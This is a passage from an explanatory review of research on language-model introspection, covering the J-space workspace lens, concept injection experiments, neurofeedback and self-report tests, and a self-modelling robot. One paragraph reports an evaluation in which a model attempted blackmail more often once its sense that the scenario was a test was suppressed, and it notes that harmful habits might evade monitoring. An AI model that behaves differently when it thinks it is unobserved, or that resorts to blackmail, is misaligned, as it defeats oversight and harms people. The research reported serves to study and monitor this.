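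Anthropic published comments by outside researchers alongside the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness, distinguish the J-space from whatever set of accessible representations the model actually has. That set might include a representation of sheepdogs, or separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space includes directions for punctuation marks and several spellings of "dog".

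The clamp doesn't remove this limitation. It shows that one-word answers about concepts such as sports and countries depended on the J-space, but these concepts usually have single-token names. A report that needs a whole sentence might depend on parts of the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one direction serves many purposes by swapping concepts in prompts that asked different things about them. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over all 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly. Sonnet may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words, and the researchers can't tell which.

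The lens also gives only a list of words. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader still has to work out how they are related, which is the problem Chalmers raised about turning active concepts into propositions. Natural language autoencoders can describe such relations, but they take more compute to train and their descriptions may include made-up details.

The part of the model's state outside the J-space probably doesn't contain many unspoken thoughts. When the researchers compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features, the features outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. That is reassuring for anyone monitoring a model, but a harmful habit could still become automatic enough to bypass the J-space.

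Monitoring through the J-space has had some success. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Sonnet had written anything. When the researchers removed these and related directions, Sonnet called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in his commentary that the intervention may partly work by stopping the model from writing certain words. Not writing that the scenario is a test could itself make blackmail more likely.

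### The lens on open models

Nanda and two collaborators report replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens made from only 25 short passages. Nanda finds the evidence for a shared working memory compelling but is less sure of its detailed properties. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about odd behavior but less useful for confirming them.

The two-step results might instead arise because "France" and "Paris" share a direction for French things in general, so that swapping the country also changes the capital without any intermediate step. In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps were about equally effective, which makes the results harder to interpret.

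Nanda's group also discovered that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, the lens showed Chinese characters for phrases like "what does this mean". The directions for these characters seemed to affect how the model interpreted the sentence. Neuronpedia's interactive site, *Jacobian lens*, lets other people try the method on models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. In its spider example, the top entry for Qwen is "spiders".

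### Comparing the J-space with a workspace in the brain

The study takes its idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialized systems in the brain work in parallel without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems. In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of this theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark because it provides a mechanistic version of the theory that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it.

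They had asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters people's awareness. The researchers then gave Sonnet sentences in which one word's vector was a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about the layer where the J-space begins, the activation stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

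Their comments also led to a test of whether Sonnet could hold back an answer. Sonnet read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in early J-space layers hardly affected Sonnet's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often. That part of the J-space seems to matter more for holding back an answer than for giving it.

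Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually accessible, but aren't convinced that these form one integrated system, because directions chosen for their influence on later words might have wide effects for many unrelated reasons.

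None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, and Anthropic takes no position on that question. Dehaene and Naccache believe there is no separate question to answer once scientists have explained how information becomes globally available. Butlin and colleagues think the matter is less simple. They regard the study as the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, but remain very uncertain whether there is any experience. They add that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad, so contents tied to words would cover only a narrow part of human experience.

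Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space is made of words because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace, and a lens built from a vocabulary of words would have no labels for that part's contents.

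## Asking a model what was planted in its activations

In the J-space study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually name a concept that researchers had planted in its activations, but it didn't have to notice the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested whether models could do both. Lindsey planted concepts in several Claude models and asked them whether they detected a thought that someone had put there.

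Planting a concept gives researchers a known state to compare with the model's report. Without one, they can't easily tell an accurate self-description from an invented one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the Dallas test, shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. People often explain addition this way in writing, so Haiku may have learned to describe addition separately from learning to do it.

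### Planting a concept

Lindsey built a vector for each concept, as in the J-space study, and added it to the residual stream at one layer with varying strength. He calls this concept injection. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say that it detected a thought and name the right concept. It also had to say that it detected a thought before it named the concept, since otherwise it could have noticed the concept by reading its own words.

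Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen concepts at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect a thought. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the answer was that there was no injected thought, but it also included the statement that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

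Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations for the successes. One was that the vectors make the model say yes to any question, but they did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no. The other was that the model might claim a detection to start talking about the concept. When Lindsey told Opus it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

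However, the wording of the question mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey treats a self-report as evidence of introspection if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
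|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Haiku's account of carrying the 1 |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | "I am a transformer", repeated from training |
| Internality | The state affects the report without going through the model's earlier output | "I keep mentioning bread", inferred from its own answer |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it finishes saying so | "I am thinking about love", when an injection has only made "love" the likeliest next word |

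The yes-or-no question is meant to test the last condition. Injecting "love" can easily make a model write "love", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model write "yes". Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and acknowledges that he did not find the metacognitive representation itself.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. In a few dozen trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought.

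Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. It named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about 75% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partial access to the content, an injection of "violin" should produce guesses such as "guitar" or "music". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think correct names mostly come later, because the injection keeps making the model more likely to say the injected word.

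Three further experiments support this. When the researchers first put the concept's name into the conversation, correct naming improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in later layers. Wrong guesses also came sooner than right ones. The wrong guess "apple" typically appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct names appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

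Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a well-known theory in psychology that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes. Qwen seems to detect a real change and then output a made-up description of what the change contains.

Their controls also weaken the evidence for detection. At many layers, an injection made Qwen answer yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected an injected thought of its own, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer.

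### How an injection leads to "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. They found features, called gates, that are active when nothing has been added to the activations and push the model toward answering "no". The layers just after an injection contain a very large number of weaker features, called evidence carriers, that respond to it, each sensitive to changes in certain directions. Together they suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes".

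The researchers checked this by setting the gates directly. When they held the gates at their normal levels during an injection, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed levels without injecting anything, Gemma produced false reports of detecting a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

This circuit helps explain why a model can detect a planted concept without being able to name it. Some evidence carriers are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". The gates combine the carriers' effects into something closer to a single quantity, which loses the topic. Detection still depends on the concept, since Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. The term "content-agnostic" therefore describes the detector's output better than it describes what triggers the detector.

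Gemma learned to tell injections from ordinary trials only after its initial training on text. Until then, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model with published intermediate versions, the ability appeared only with a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training may also hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false detections rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained one extra vector that raised detection of unfamiliar concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false detections. They think this vector mainly made Gemma more assertive in its reports. Low detection rates may therefore partly reflect a bias against answering "yes".

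Gemma may know that something is wrong, or it may only turn a bare signal into a sentence. "I detect an injected thought" states a proposition, but the prompt supplied most of it by explaining what an injected thought is and asking for a yes or no. The circuit may contribute only how strongly the gates are suppressed. Similarly, a sensor switches on a dashboard warning light, and the manual explains what the light means.

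If a model has knowledge of its altered state rather than just a signal, it should be able to do more with the information. Qwen's answers about hands and cows suggest that its signal is not closely tied to the idea of an altered state. The best evidence for knowledge comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He put the word "bread" into Opus's answer where it didn't belong, and Opus later called it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, Opus accepted the word as intended. Opus seems to have used a record of its earlier state to judge what it had meant to say, even though no prompt mentioned injected thoughts. That is more than producing a signal, though it doesn't establish that Opus had a belief about its earlier state.

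### Altered activations or a strange prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's activations were unusual in exactly the trials where someone had altered them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated unusual activations from altered ones with a "gaslight" condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it, without altering its activations.

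Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections fairly well when the only other option was that nothing had happened, but they also often classified the gaslight prompts as injections. When the researchers added "a manipulation of the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general.

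The result shows that these models are poor at identifying the cause of an unusual state. It is weaker evidence that they don't notice the state, since a person can notice her heart racing without knowing whether coffee or fear caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and counts anomaly detection as introspection, provided that the report depends on the change internally and does not just translate it into an answer.

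For a system to count as monitoring itself, Singh and colleagues require a second-order computation, one that represents something about another of the system's representations. They compare this to a program that can inspect descriptions of its own variables as well as use the variables. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is too long could detect many injections without monitoring anything in this sense. Its reports might match those of a system that does monitor itself, so researchers can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone. They would also have to examine the mechanism, as Macar and colleagues began to do.

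Models that process images can make a similar mistake about where a concept came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) tests whether such models report an injected concept as a thought or as part of the picture. When the researchers replaced a real image's activations with those of a plain gray image by layer 15, the models could again correctly report the concept as a thought. Later replacements did not help, and the models often said they could see the injected concept.

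Another test from November checks whether a model can tell where an injection occurred. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of OLMo's training | Probe | Model's answer |
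|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The base model did well without the post-training that yes-or-no detection seems to require, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the change was made at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The changes were also four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network. Because the changes were so easy to read, these results are weak evidence about whether a model could report the reasons for a decision.

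### Reports that bypass the state

A model's report about itself can be accurate, and can even change when researchers intervene, without depending on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have taught it to take risks and, separately, to say that it does.

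Naming an injected concept has the same weakness. The "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model can give the right answer without monitoring its state. Morris and Plunkett considered the yes-or-no question of whether a concept was injected more informative, because nothing about bread suggests an injection. They later added a note to their post saying that this question may not avoid the problem either. A good test needs an intervention that changes a state and could plausibly lead to an accurate report only through that state.

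Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, looked for such a test in the activity of single neurons, which has an exact value that researchers can overwrite. If a neuron is usually active on greetings, a model could learn to report high activity whenever it reads "hello", without using the neuron's value. Researchers can check for this by setting the neuron to a low value on "hello" and seeing whether the model then reports low activity.

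In the October study, Tang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, mostly versions of Llama 3.2 1B, to report neurons, attention weights or sparse autoencoder features. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched natural values but often did not match overwritten ones. The correlation with overwritten values reached 0.86 for some neurons in an early layer at words near the question. The reports were no better than chance for signals in late layers at earlier words.

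The researchers then overwrote values during training and required the model to report the new ones:

loss = *w* × error on natural values + (1 − *w*) × error on overwritten values + β × change from the original model

Here *w* balances the two kinds of report, and β sets the penalty for changing the model's ordinary predictions. Training this way removed most of the bypassing and improved reports of natural values in unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the models could not report neurons or layers they had not trained on, so each had learned to report specific activations rather than to inspect itself in general.

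*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), also from October, studies preferences, which are much more complex than a single neuron. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes, so one might care a lot about how quiet a washing machine is and little about its price. The training used only choices, never descriptions of the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

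Early in training, the model's choices fitted the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it used. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to make good choices some time before it could describe them accurately. Similarly, Haiku could add but described its method incorrectly.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of faithful reporting that did not depend on the reports' content. For 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter, they estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Faithful reporters seem to use more of the same parts of the weights for both tasks. If this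 works beyond such simple preferences, an inspector could get evidence that a report is grounded without understanding what it says.

A state can also affect a model's behavior without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. It changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. Before that training, however, none of their questions led the model to report the state more often than in matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. The label "pain" refers to how the researchers derived the state and is not evidence that the model felt anything.

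### What a model can tell that an outsider can't

A self-report is most useful if it contains something an observer could not have worked out from external evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Binder and colleagues tested for this privileged access. They trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second model predicted it.

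This suggests that the first model used information that was missing from the records. But as Singh and colleagues point out, it may have answered the hypothetical question internally and then reported the result. For example, it could predict which of two words it would choose by choosing one. This gives it an advantage over another model, which would choose differently, but doesn't require it to represent any fact about its own states.

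Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for privileged access in models' knowledge of language, which might seem an easy case because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. They compared these probabilities with the models' answers about which sentences are grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models seemed to predict measurements of their own activations from a few examples. In one, a model read short descriptions of behavior and predicted which of two groups its activation fell into. The groups were closely related to whether the behavior was ethical, so the model could have answered from the text alone. When the researchers defined the groups using randomly shuffled labels, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always giving the more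 common answer.

In another experiment, models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt included the false claim that the capital is Rome. Probes that received only the input vectors for two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this at least as well as the models did. Properties of the names, such as how common they are, may have been enough to make these predictions.

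Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Their supporting evidence includes work in which models learned to explain their own computations. Such training could be useful even where untrained models fail, but Tang and colleagues' results show why accurate explanations do not establish that a model is using the states it describes.

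### How much should "introspection" require?

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a lightweight definition of introspection, in which a language model accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. The standard test case is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model might infer that its temperature is high because its last paragraph was wild. This fits the definition because the temperature affected the paragraph and the paragraph affected the inference.

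Anyone else who read the paragraph could have drawn the same conclusion. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models failed this test because they predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Lindsey's internality condition would also exclude the example, because the evidence passes through the model's own output.

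The stricter definition has the drawback that whether a model introspects depends on what outsiders can do. Rubin and colleagues' probe located altered sentences more accurately than OLMo did, and a linear probe takes little compute to run. If someone with access to the activations counts as a third party, OLMo was not introspecting, and a better probe could mean that another model no longer counts as introspecting, even though that model hasn't changed. Restricting outsiders to the model's text avoids this result. But the broader comparison may matter more to an inspector who can read the activations, because it indicates whether asking the model adds anything.

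Singh and colleagues' condition of second-order computation is about how the system produces a report, not whether it does better than an outsider. They note that this condition belongs to one family of philosophical theories. On other theories, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, or find out whether they believe it will rain by looking at the sky. A language model could meet those standards without any inner monitor. Other philosophers object to attributing even lightweight introspection to language models, partly because they doubt that a model has a lasting subject whose states it could know.

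Anthropic wrote in its public summary of Lindsey's work that a model is capable of introspection if it correctly identifies its private internal states, and referred readers to the paper for qualifications. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* warns that people tend to read too much into these experiments. The word "introspection" can encourage this because in people it suggests a general ability to examine one's thoughts, while the models in these studies mostly reported narrow facts about artificial changes to their activations. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) uses the more modest term "proprioception", which in people is the sense of where their limbs are.

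## Robots and language models that track themselves without sentences

The models in the injection experiments answered in words, so it is hard to separate what they detected from what they had learned to say. A robot without language avoids this problem. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body by moving, then found a new way to walk after losing part of a leg.

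### Working out a body from its movements

The robot had eight motorized joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its program did not specify how its limbs fitted together. It began with a random movement, recorded the resulting tilt and then repeated three steps:

1. It generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body with its own arrangement of limbs, and adjusted them to reproduce the tilt readings so far.
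2. It tried out possible movements on the simulated bodies and picked the one for which their predictions disagreed most.
3. It carried out that movement and recorded the new readings.

A movement is informative when the candidates disagree about its result. If three candidates predict tilts of −10, 5 and 20 degrees, the real reading will probably rule out two of them, but it will rule out almost nothing if they predict 10, 11 and 12 degrees.

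After 16 movements, the robot took its best candidate model of itself and searched in simulation for a way of walking before trying it physically. Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was that the robot builds a model of itself. A planetary rover that learned by physical trial and error might "damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

In 30 runs, the robot found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times. Two versions that made the same number of movements but chose them at random found it 7 and 8 times. The robot could not check its models against its actual body, but disagreement among the candidate models gave some warning, since runs with more disagreement tended to end with less accurate models.

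After the robot lost the lower part of a leg, it restarted the loop from its best model, this time keeping the arrangement of limbs and varying only their lengths. The shortened leg was 9.7 cm long, and the robot's estimates were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the versions that moved at random. It then used the new self-model to find a different gait that moved it forward.

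Later robots learn to predict their own structure and movement, and keep correcting these predictions with sensor data. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* cites several such robots, along with legged robots that rely on sensing their own bodies when their vision becomes unreliable.

The 2006 robot's self-model guided its behavior but contained no sentences. Bongard and his colleagues considered using a neural network, which they thought would be closer to biology, but chose an explicit simulation partly because people can check one by looking at it. The robot could perhaps have used a self-model that nobody could read, but the researchers would then have found it much harder to tell whether the model was right.

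### Showing a model its activations as a score

Researchers can test whether language models track and control their own activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, to do this. In one human version, people look at frightening pictures while a computer turns their brain activity into a fear score. They watch the score and try to lower it by any mental strategy that works.

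The researchers averaged a language model's activations over a sentence, took the dot product with a chosen direction and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. They showed the model up to several hundred labeled sentences, then asked it either to predict the label of a new sentence, to write a sentence that would get a particular label, or to shift its activations toward a label while processing a sentence the researchers had chosen.

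The sentences described moral and immoral behavior. One direction came from a probe for morality, so people could recognize its meaning. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they capture. Most of these had little or no overlap with the morality direction and no clear meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict labels fastest and most accurately for the morality direction. It also did fairly well on the principal components, especially those that captured the most variation. Its control of these directions followed a similar pattern, but was much weaker when the model could not choose the sentence. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than their activations have. Even so, the control was not very precise, because prompts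 aimed at one of the leading principal components usually shifted it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

Success with the morality direction has a simpler explanation, since a reader without access to the activations might notice that kind acts get a 1 in the examples and write another kind act. Singh and colleagues raised the same worry about predicting labels. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this worry by altering the model's internal state and testing whether its report changes, and calls the positive results preliminary.

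Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that even fixing the sentence doesn't exclude the simpler explanation. The model may still plan a kind sentence of its own, and that plan could affect its activations while it processes the fixed one. The researchers therefore removed the labeled examples. Their models repeated one sentence for 50 turns and received only a score from 0 to 100 after each turn, with no explanation of what it measured. Someone reading the conversation couldn't work out which internal property earned a high score.

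If a model controlled its activations, rewarding opposite properties should have moved them in opposite directions. In the case Aoki and colleagues show in most detail, a probe's reading of how positive the sentence was rose whichever property they rewarded, and even when the scores were random. Across all settings, 45 of 120 tests found a significant difference in the right direction. The effects were small and concentrated in one model and one set of sentences. Half of these tests concerned what the models said about the sentence rather than the activations.

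### Raising a score by two points

In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested the simpler explanation in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They had one model write the sentences and computed the score from another model's activations. If access to its own activations helped, a model should be better at moving its own score than an equally skilled outside model.

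Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points in 20 turns, and Qwen3.5 27B moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, even though the researchers had designed most of the 42 scores to be hard to guess from the text. The two models had apparently learned from the feedback which sentences scored well.

The researchers then fixed the sentence for ten models and measured

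control = (real − random, when told to raise) − (real − random, when told to lower)

Here "real" is the average score when the model sees its true scores, and "random" is the average when it sees made-up ones. Suppose the real average is 52 and the random average is 51 when the model tries to raise the score, and they are 50 and 51 when it tries to lower it. The differences are 1 and −1, so control is 1 − (−1) = 2 points. Subtracting the random average removes changes that would have happened anyway as the conversation grew longer.

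Three models showed some control after 30 turns. Qwen3.5 27B reached 1.8 points, Qwen3.6 27B reached 1.1, and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. These effects are tiny on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points, but the sentence never changed, so word choice can't explain them.

For the two Qwen models, the effect was the same whether or not the researchers explained how they calculated the score. In that respect it is a little like a cyclist's know-how. But Baldelli and colleagues don't know how the effect arises and don't claim that it is introspection. The scores in the conversation might influence the activations without the model representing its own state.

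### Recognizing noise and dropout

Planting a concept in a model's activations can make the model say the corresponding word, so naming the concept is weak evidence of self-monitoring. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using changes that carry no meaning. Dropout sets random entries of a vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a dropout rate of one half, (2, 0.5, −1) might become (4, 0, −2). Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each entry, so the same vector might become (2.1, 0.3, −0.9).

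Researchers showed eight open models two sentences, disturbed each model's activations on one of the sentences, and asked the model which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The models still answered easy questions about the two sentences correctly, so the disturbance was not simply biasing them toward choosing that sentence.

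Given only one sentence, the models had to answer whether there had been a disturbance. No model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time when there was none. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. These models could therefore detect a change that had no content to name. This fits the earlier finding that detection doesn't depend on recognizing the planted concept.

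Identifying the kind of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3 32B was strongly biased toward the answer "dropout", but when the options were "masking" and "jitter", its accuracy on noise reached 86.7%. Its accuracy rose with the strength of both disturbances. Only one other model, Qwen3.8 27B, showed this pattern, and neither showed it with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". These two models seem to connect the disturbances with the meanings of the words. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could also tell the disturbances apart. They are puzzled by how a model links an internal change to a word it learned from text, since the models' technical documents mention no training with either disturbance.

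Meaning may matter more when a model has to learn to notice changes. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama 1B to pick the one sentence in ten whose activations they had altered. Its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% when they trained it with concept vectors, but only to 14.9% with random noise. They think the model may have adapted too closely to the noise it saw in training.

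They also report that training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, but average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Their clearest warning is about yes-or-no questions. In Llama 8B, an injection made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or about whether people can breathe underwater.

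### Training a model to report its own routing

Artificially disturbing a model doesn't show whether it can report what normally happens inside it. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Jonas Geiping trained models to make such reports. His main example uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Geiping asked questions such as which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the token "cat". The answer isn't visible in the text, but anyone with access to the computation can check it.

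He calls this proprioception and distinguishes it from introspection. A person's arm has a position whether or not she senses it, and other people can see whether she is right about it. He argues that introspective reports often can't be checked independently in this way. A report counts as proprioception only if the state it describes exists independently of the report, isn't visible in the text, and changes the report when it varies naturally, even if the text stays the same.

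Training changes the routing, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be correct. A model trained on old answers could improve only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same computation he used for the training step. He also compared the models with a lookup table that gave the most common answer for the same token and question. The results for LFM2.5 8B, a small open model, were as follows.

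| Question about a token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was the likeliest next token, apart from the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| From which layer on did the top prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the routing weight did the leading expert get? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

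A version trained only on the first question got 70.5% right. The last two rows show that the model barely learned to answer some of the other questions. The lookup table ignores the surrounding text, so some of the model's advantage could come from reading the context.

When two experts are nearly tied, rounding errors can change which one ranks first for the same text, depending on whether the model processes it alone or alongside others. This allowed a stricter test. The model usually named one of the two experts, but it picked the top-ranked one no more often than chance. So the reports didn't track the state in the cases that best fit Geiping's third condition. They were more accurate when he changed the routing artificially, staying above chance except when he replaced the top expert with a completely random one.

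The training changed little else. Probes worked about as well on the models' activations as before, and measures of honesty stayed broadly the same. The models claimed less often to have human attributes, such as a body. But the study doesn't show that the models use what they report for anything, whereas the robot's self-model determined how it walked.

### Would a thermostat know itself?

If self-knowledge only requires reliably tracking one's own state and using that information for control, the robot had it. It had access to its body's state, much as a person can know where her arm is in the dark. The usual objection is that a thermostat would then have self-knowledge too. A laptop is a better example, because a thermostat tracks the temperature of a room rather than its own state. A laptop measures the temperature of its own processor and turns on a fan when the processor gets hot, but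 few people would call that self-knowledge.

A defender of the standard can require more than tracking. The laptop links one number to one response, whereas the robot's self-model predicts the results of movements the robot has never made and is used to identify damage and plan a gait. The robot also looks for evidence that would show which of its models are wrong. An objector could still call this a more elaborate control system and deny that any amount of elaboration produces knowledge. But the stricter requirement does answer the objection that anything with a sensor meets the standard.

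The higher standard also excludes most of the evidence from language models. Detecting noise is closer to what the laptop's temperature sensor does, since the model only has to register that something has changed. Geiping's models can answer several kinds of questions about themselves, but he gives no evidence that they test or revise their answers. The two Qwen models adjusted to feedback, but by less than two points, and the adjustment may not have involved a self-model.

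### Turning a self-model into statements

Someone could accept that the robot knows its body but argue that this knowledge is propositional. "The damaged leg is 9.7 cm long" is a proposition, and enough statements like it would describe the whole simulated body. The routing reports, such as "expert 12 ranked highest", are already propositions because they are either true or false.

A state can be described in sentences without consisting of sentences held true. A city map supports thousands of statements about which street leads where, but a driver can follow the map without going through them. The robot likewise runs its simulation without stating anything. Some philosophers regard knowing how to do something as a kind of knowing that something is the case. They could still say the robot knows that a certain way of moving is a way to walk. The example can't settle whether they are right,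 because they and their opponents agree about everything the robot does.

The robot is also an unusually easy case for translation, since its self-model stores the length of each limb as a separate number. A researcher could read the number for the damaged leg, or type in the correct one so that the robot wouldn't need to run its tests. If the self-model were a neural network, there might be no single number for the leg. The robot could walk just as well, but to find out what it had learned about its leg, a researcher would have to interpret its activations, as with any other network.

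## Churchland's direct introspection of brain states and its critics

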